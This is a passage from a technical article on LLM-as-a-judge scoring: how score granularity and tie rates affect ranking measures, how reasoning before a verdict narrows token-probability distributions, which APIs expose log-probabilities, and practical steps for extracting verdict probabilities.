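| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.1% | 5.1% | 53.7% | 37.8% |

The tournament produced at most about half as many ties, but all three judges were worse at finding a best response with it. Nemotron did barely better than the 35.7% expected from random choice. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel a constant position bias but double the number of comparisons.

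The evidence for choosing among four answers is mixed. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg found that adding direct comparisons raised the share of the possible gain captured from 20.7% to 51.3%, but he had all six comparisons for almost none of the prompts. In a smaller test where he ran every comparison, separate ratings captured more of the gain than comparisons did, with 26.2% against 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 79.8% against 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The smaller test is inconclusive, since GPT-5's ratings captured only 21% on the full set of 5,000 prompts.

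The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of texts, because n texts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce it by first comparing each text with two others, so that it appears once in each position, and then comparing every text with only the most promising few. In a test with 20 attempts at each task, comparing against three promising attempts gave a success rate of 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons, while comparing every pair gave 67.4% with 13,111. Their method also combines the two remedies by showing the judge both texts and using expected ratings.

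### Why tau-b favours coarse scores

The choice of measure can hide the benefit of finer scores. In the three-text example from Gondara and colleagues, the judge that accepts A and B and rejects C orders two pairs correctly and ties the third. Tau-a, which doesn't adjust for ties, is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b divides by √(2 × 3) instead of 3, because one pair is tied, and gives 0.82.

A finer judge has to put A and B in some order:

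| Judge's order | Tau-b | Tau-a | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B tied, then C | 0.82 | 0.67 | 50% |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |

If the finer judge orders A and B by chance, it will pick A half the time, just like the coarse judge, which accepts both. Its average tau-a is also 0.67, but its average tau-b is 0.67 instead of 0.82. To match the coarse judge's tau-b, it would have to order A and B correctly about 72% of the time. A judge that orders them correctly 65% of the time would pick A more often than the coarse judge but still have a lower tau-b.

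When the human scores have no ties, the general relation is

tau-b = tau-a / √(1 − t),

where t is the share of pairs that the judge ties. If half the pairs are ties, tau-b is 41% higher than tau-a. Tau-a also equals twice the accuracy minus 1 if ties count as half, so it measures what happens when a program breaks ties at random.

Ties for first place are common in practice. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of prompts with accept-or-reject verdicts, 60% to 66% with ratings from 1 to 5, and 40% to 47% with ratings from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's top-scoring response was among the best in 50.5% of cases with verdicts, 58.2% with ratings from 1 to 5, and 60.7% with ratings from 0 to 100. As in the rounding model, the first few extra levels helped most.

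On the hard story pairs in the 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the yes-probability's lead over the written rating is slightly larger under tau-a than under tau-b. The rounding model predicts this for a reasonably accurate judge, though the lead could still be due to chance.

### What a tie costs

Finer scores help with close texts, but choosing the wrong one of two close texts does little harm. In the rounding model without noise, the average loss from a choice between two texts is the gap in quality multiplied by the chance of picking the worse text:

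average loss = d × (1/2 − d/(2w)).

The loss peaks at an eighth of a step, when the gap is half a step. If the ratings are multiples of five on a scale of 0 to 100, that is only 0.6 points. Stretching a scale of 1 to 5 to the same range makes each step 25 points wide, so the greatest loss is 3.1 points.

The loss can be much larger if the judge's steps are uneven. A judge that gives 95 to everything from good to outstanding has one wide step at the top of its scale. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 that all tie for the highest rating. Picking one of them at random gives an average quality of 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best answer.

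*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found such ties when a judge scored transcriptions of tables. Even when two transcriptions differed by more than 0.05 in their similarity to the correct table, on a scale of 0 to 1, their scores tied in 42.2% of pairs on one dataset and 23.6% on another. Choosing the best of eight transcriptions by the judge's scores was no better than choosing at random, although the test had only 40 cases.

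When a later stage such as training depends on many choices, the benefit of finer scores may become too small to detect. This may be why no scoring format reliably beat another in the training experiment by Gondara and colleagues. They took DeepSeek's top-scoring response to each prompt and kept the best 10%, 25% or 50% of these for training.

At 50%, models trained on the selected data beat strong reference answers more often than models trained on random responses did. Across the four evaluation judges, the advantage was 2.6 to 8.6 percentage points when the selection used verdicts, 5.4 to 11.0 points when it used ratings from 1 to 5, and 3.8 to 9.1 points when it used ratings from 0 to 100.

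When the researchers kept 10% of the responses, on average only 2% of those selected with either of two formats were selected with both. When they kept half, the average was 15%. Training on 400 selected responses worked about as well as training on all 15,406.

The experiment could reliably detect differences in win rate of about 3 to 5 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from finer scores. It also included no models trained on the responses GPT-4 scored highest, so it cannot show whether a ranking closer to GPT-4's would have produced better training data.

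## Reasoning before the verdict and access to token probabilities

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the score, and some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, always reason before they reply. Such a judge has usually written an argument for one answer before it gives its verdict, so the token probabilities show little uncertainty. Some providers do not return token probabilities at all.

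### One argument or many

Suppose a judge reasons about Maya's story before answering "yes" or "no". In 70% of runs it praises the clear plot and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. In the other 30% it notices that Maya goes home without having left the building, and gives "yes" only 0.05. A developer who runs the judge once will see one of these two numbers. The probability averaged over all the arguments that the judge might write is

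p(yes | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(yes | x, r),

where x is the prompt, including the story, and the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning r. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.70.

The 0.98 is an accurate probability for the next token after that argument, but it doesn't include the chance that the judge would have argued for the other answer. Expected ratings have the same limitation, because they average only over the ratings the judge could give after one argument.

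There are too many possible arguments to compute the full sum, but a developer can sample several and average the yes-probabilities that follow them. Setting the temperature to 0 gives the yes-probability after a single argument instead of an average, and that argument may differ between runs. When Gulati and Wunder repeated greedy decoding, only about 47% of the outputs were identical.

Asking for an immediate answer does not give the average either, because the judge has to assess the whole story in the computation for one token and may miss a flaw that reasoning would have revealed. The advantage is that the judge has not yet narrowed its uncertainty by following a single argument.

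### How reasoning changed the scores

Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing by running each judge with and without a request for a short explanation before the verdict. When GPT-4o rated single responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its rating distribution fell from 0.103 of the scale's range without an explanation to 0.039 with one, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on their scale of 1 to 9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.101 to 0.060. It fell in every condition they measured for these two models. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses instead of rating them, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

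The next table shows how reasoning affected accuracy on RewardBench. All figures use the mean of the distribution. For the last two columns, the judge saw each pair in both orders and stated which response was better.

| Judge | Separate ratings, with reasoning | Separate ratings, without | Direct choice, with reasoning | Direct choice, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
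| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made the three small judges 7 to 11 points less accurate when they rated responses separately, but 5 to 21 points more accurate when they chose between two. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is harder, so for a small model the help from reasoning outweighs the lost information. The largest difference in direct choices was for Prometheus on MT-Bench, where removing the explanation cut accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below guessing. Still, each judge's best result in the table came without reasoning.

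Much of the harm that explanations do to separate ratings affects only the mean. Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges when the score was the mean, and by 1.4 points when it was the most likely rating. For Llama, removing it raised the accuracy of the most likely rating from 69.6% to 72.2%. GPT-4o's most likely rating was slightly more accurate with reasoning, at 85.1% compared with 84.0% on RewardBench and 81.9% compared with 80.5% on MT-Bench. A developer who keeps only the written number therefore has less reason to avoid explanations than one who reads the distribution.

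GPT-4o also ranked whole lists of responses more accurately without intermediate steps. On MT-Bench, its written rankings ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly when it produced the list directly and 83.7% when it first compared every pair. On RM-Bench, which was built to test subtle differences, the figures were 69.9% and 62.4%.

Another of their results shows that averaging over even two arguments helps. Llama compared two responses once in each order, explaining its choice each time, and could also call a tie. Combining the most likely verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the two distributions and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. When the orders led to opposite verdicts, the first method could only call a tie, but the second could use the model's greater confidence in one of them.

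These experiments used one explanation prompt for each type of judgement, and the judges wrote a single short explanation with greedy decoding. They do not show what happens when a judge reasons at length or when a developer averages over many explanations.

### Judges trained to reason

Models trained to reason at length do not always put nearly all the probability on one rating. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* had three models rate 5,717 answers to questions about images from 1 to 5. A single rating had more than 99% of the probability for 43.0% of answers with Phi-4-reasoning-vision, a 15-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning. The figure was 25.6% for LLaVA-Critic, a smaller model trained as a judge, and 83.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning.

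A concentrated distribution can still contain useful information. The researchers trained a predictor on the log-probabilities of the five ratings to give a range that would contain the human rating about 90% of the time. Gemini's log-probabilities produced the narrowest ranges, 2.85 points wide on average, compared with 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. The researchers attribute this to the relative sizes of the small probabilities, which can show, for example, whether the second most likely rating is next to the first or far from it. But even 2.85 points covers most of the 1 to 5 scale, so none of the three judges gave precise scores.

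In tests by Kwok and colleagues, judges analysed two attempts at a task before scoring them, and averaging over several arguments helped much more in some tests than in others. For 500 pairs of robot videos, the judge Qwen 3.6 35B picked the attempt that had made more progress 81.5% of the time with one evaluation and 87.4% with an average of eight. On Terminal-Bench, averaging 16 evaluations from Gemini improved the result by only 2.8 points. Averaging reduces the effect of differences between arguments, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes in nearly all of them.

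### Which models return probabilities

A developer who wants token probabilities has fewer models to choose from than one who wants written ratings. At OpenAI, access depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two cannot supply a yes-probability.

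| Model | Log-probabilities | Tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | None |
| Open-weight models on the developer's own hardware | Yes | Up to the whole vocabulary |

The limit of 20 for OpenAI's models comes from the reference page for its Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. OpenAI allowed only five in December 2023. LangChain, a software library that connects programs to language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 and warns that the token a model chose may not be the most likely one on the list. A program should therefore look up the verdict it needs instead of reading the first entry.

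Kwok and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 return only written replies, without token probabilities. A developer can still ask Claude for a written rating or sample its verdict repeatedly.

Open-weight models are the most flexible, because the developer runs the software that computes the probabilities. Gulati and Wunder read the full distribution from three such models. Kwok and colleagues ran Qwen 3.6 35B with SGLang, a program for serving open models, and used the 20 most likely tokens.

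Getting token probabilities from a GPT-6 model requires turning its reasoning off. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this may worsen scores only slightly when a judge rates each text separately, but they tested older models that wrote short explanations. A developer could take a few hundred texts with human scores and check which matches those scores better, the yes-probability with reasoning off or the written rating with reasoning on.

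Even with access to token probabilities, the score would still depend on a single argument. OpenAI says its log-probabilities cover the tokens in the message it returns. If a model reasoned privately and then replied "Yes", the probability of that token would depend on the hidden reasoning before it.

### What a limit of 20 tokens does to a score

A list of 20 tokens is nearly always enough for a yes-or-no question. When Gulati and Wunder cut their full distributions to the top 20, the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in all six tests. The limit also rarely matters on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, as long as each rating is a single token.

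Kwok and colleagues used a 20-level scale with one letter per level, so a list of the 20 most likely tokens covers the whole scale only if it contains nothing but those letters. If a lower-case letter or a quotation mark appears on the list, it takes the place of one of the levels. The missing level is an unlikely one, so the expected rating changes very little.

A developer can calculate how much the missing ratings could change the expected rating on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose the listed ratings have a total probability of 0.96 and an average of 80. The true expected rating is 76.8 if the remaining 0.04 is all on a rating of 0, and 80.8 if it is all on 100. The usual formula divides by 0.96 and gives 80. If two texts score 80 and 79 with this much probability missing, a developer cannot tell from the list which has the higher expected rating.

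No token missing from the list can also be more likely than the last one listed. Suppose the forms of "yes" add up to 0.98, the last listed token has a probability of 0.0001, and no form of "no" appears. The four forms of "no" can then add up to at most 0.0004, so the normalised score is at least about 0.9996. Treating the missing probability as 0 gives a score of 1, which is close enough for most purposes.

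Log-odds are more sensitive to this choice, because a p(no) of 0 makes them infinite. A program has to replace the 0 with some small number, and a fixed number can reverse the order of two texts. Suppose both texts have a p(yes) of 0.98 and both lists extend down to a probability of 0.000001. Text A has a single form of "no" on its list, at 0.000002, and text B has none. If the program gives B a p(no) of 0.00001, the value that *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used for missing ratings, B gets log-odds of 11.5 and A gets 13.1, although "no" was less likely for B. Using the smallest probability on the list instead would raise B to 13.8 and put it first. Texts with no listed "no" would still be hard to rank against one another.

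### Sampling verdicts instead

If a model returns no probabilities, a developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The share of "yes" replies is an estimate of the yes-probability, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. With a true probability of 0.9 and 20 samples, the standard error is 0.067, so estimates of 0.85 and 0.95 would both be unsurprising. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 900 samples.

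Twenty samples can also give only 21 different scores, from 0/20 to 20/20. This is a serious limitation for good texts, where most yes-probabilities are close to 1. If two stories have true yes-probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, their shares of "yes" replies will tie about 50% of the time. The story with the higher probability will come out ahead 39% of the time and behind 10%. Reading the probability of "yes" directly from the distribution would separate them with a single reading.

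Reading the distribution is also much cheaper than drawing repeated samples. If the prompt and story take up 600 tokens, the model processes 600 tokens and writes one for a single reading. For twenty samples, it processes 12,000 and writes 20, although providers may charge less for stored prompts that are reused. If each reply includes 300 tokens of reasoning, the model writes another 6,000 tokens.

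The temperature also affects the estimate. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 will output "yes" in 90% of samples at a temperature of 1, but in 96% at 0.7, because a lower temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. Developers who want to estimate the original probability therefore need a temperature of 1. OpenAI does not accept a temperature setting for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, so developers have to use the default.

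Some replies may be neither "yes" nor "no". If the model allows it, adding the same constant to the logits of the tokens "Yes" and "No" can prevent this. According to OpenAI, a value of 100 should make the model choose only those tokens. The difference between their logits stays the same, so the share of "yes" replies then estimates the normalised score for the two tokens.

When the judge reasons before its verdict, repeated sampling has one advantage over reading the probability of "yes" after a single argument. Each sample contains a new argument, so the share of "yes" replies estimates the average probability over arguments. For Maya's story, that share would approach 0.70, while a single reading would give 0.98 or 0.05.

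If the probabilities are also available, averaging them over several arguments is slightly more precise than counting verdicts. The gain is small when the arguments are decisive. With 20 arguments about Maya's story, the standard error would be 0.102 from counting verdicts and 0.095 from averaging the probabilities. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which argument the judge writes, so sampling more arguments is the best way to reduce it.

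### Using a second model's probabilities

Kwok and colleagues tested another solution for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 first writes an analysis of two attempts. A program then sends the task, the attempts and the analysis to Gemini and calculates expected ratings from Gemini's probabilities on the 20-level scale.

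These scores were no better at picking the correct attempt than GPT-5.5's own ratings with ties broken at random. The experiment gives better evidence that a strong model's analysis can help a weaker judge. Gemini was 80.1% accurate in a single evaluation with GPT-5.5's analysis, and 77.5% accurate without it when 16 evaluations were averaged.

The probabilities measure Gemini's uncertainty after it has read GPT-5.5's analysis, and GPT-5.5 might have been more or less certain. If the analysis is persuasive but wrong, Gemini may assign a high probability to the wrong verdict. Both models must also read both attempts, which uses many tokens when the attempts are long. The method is most useful to a developer who needs a continuous score, perhaps as a training reward. Someone who only wants to pick the better attempt can use GPT-5.5's ratings and choose at random when they tie.

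### Finding the verdict in a long answer

When a judge reasons before it answers, the program has to find the right token among hundreds. A mistake here may go unnoticed, because every position has a distribution and the wrong one can still produce a plausible score. These steps prevent most errors:

1. Ask for the verdict at the end, after a label that is unlikely to appear in the reasoning, such as "Final score:". A simple label is best. The small models that Wang and colleagues tested often left out the brackets that the prompt had specified.
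2. Tell the judge not to mention a score earlier in its reply. If it has already written "this deserves an 8", the final 8 is mostly a copy and will have a probability close to 1 whatever the judge's doubts were. If an earlier score appears anyway, its first appearance may be the more informative place to read the distribution.
3. Find the last occurrence of the label in the text, then work out which token follows it by adding up the lengths of the tokens. OpenAI's interface also returns each token as a list of bytes. Counting bytes is safer than counting characters, because one token may contain only part of an emoji or an accented letter.
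4. Check that the token at this position matches the written verdict. Some models attach the space to the number and others write it as a separate token, which moves the verdict one place along. If the number takes up several tokens, the program needs the probability of each part.
5. Add up the probability of all the permitted verdicts at this position. If the total is low, the program has probably found the wrong place or the judge has ignored the format.
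6. Record failures separately instead of giving them a score.

With an open-weight model, prefilling removes the need to search for the verdict token. The developer lets the judge write its reasoning, removes any verdict at the end, adds "Final score:" and sends everything back to the model. The verdict should then be the next token. Wang and colleagues also prefilled their open models' responses when the judges gave ratings without explanations.

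The second request must reproduce the first exactly, including the model's hidden formatting. Gulati and Wunder's software stops if it cannot rebuild the original judge prompt, because a small difference could shift the position without causing a visible error.

Developers who want an explanation, but don't want the reasoning to narrow the distribution, can ask for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards. As Wang and colleagues point out, the explanation then supports whichever verdict the judge wrote, so it may not mention the uncertainty that the probabilities show. They suggest having the judge write an explanation for each of several possible verdicts. For Maya's story, this could produce one explanation that praises the plot and another that notes she never left the building.
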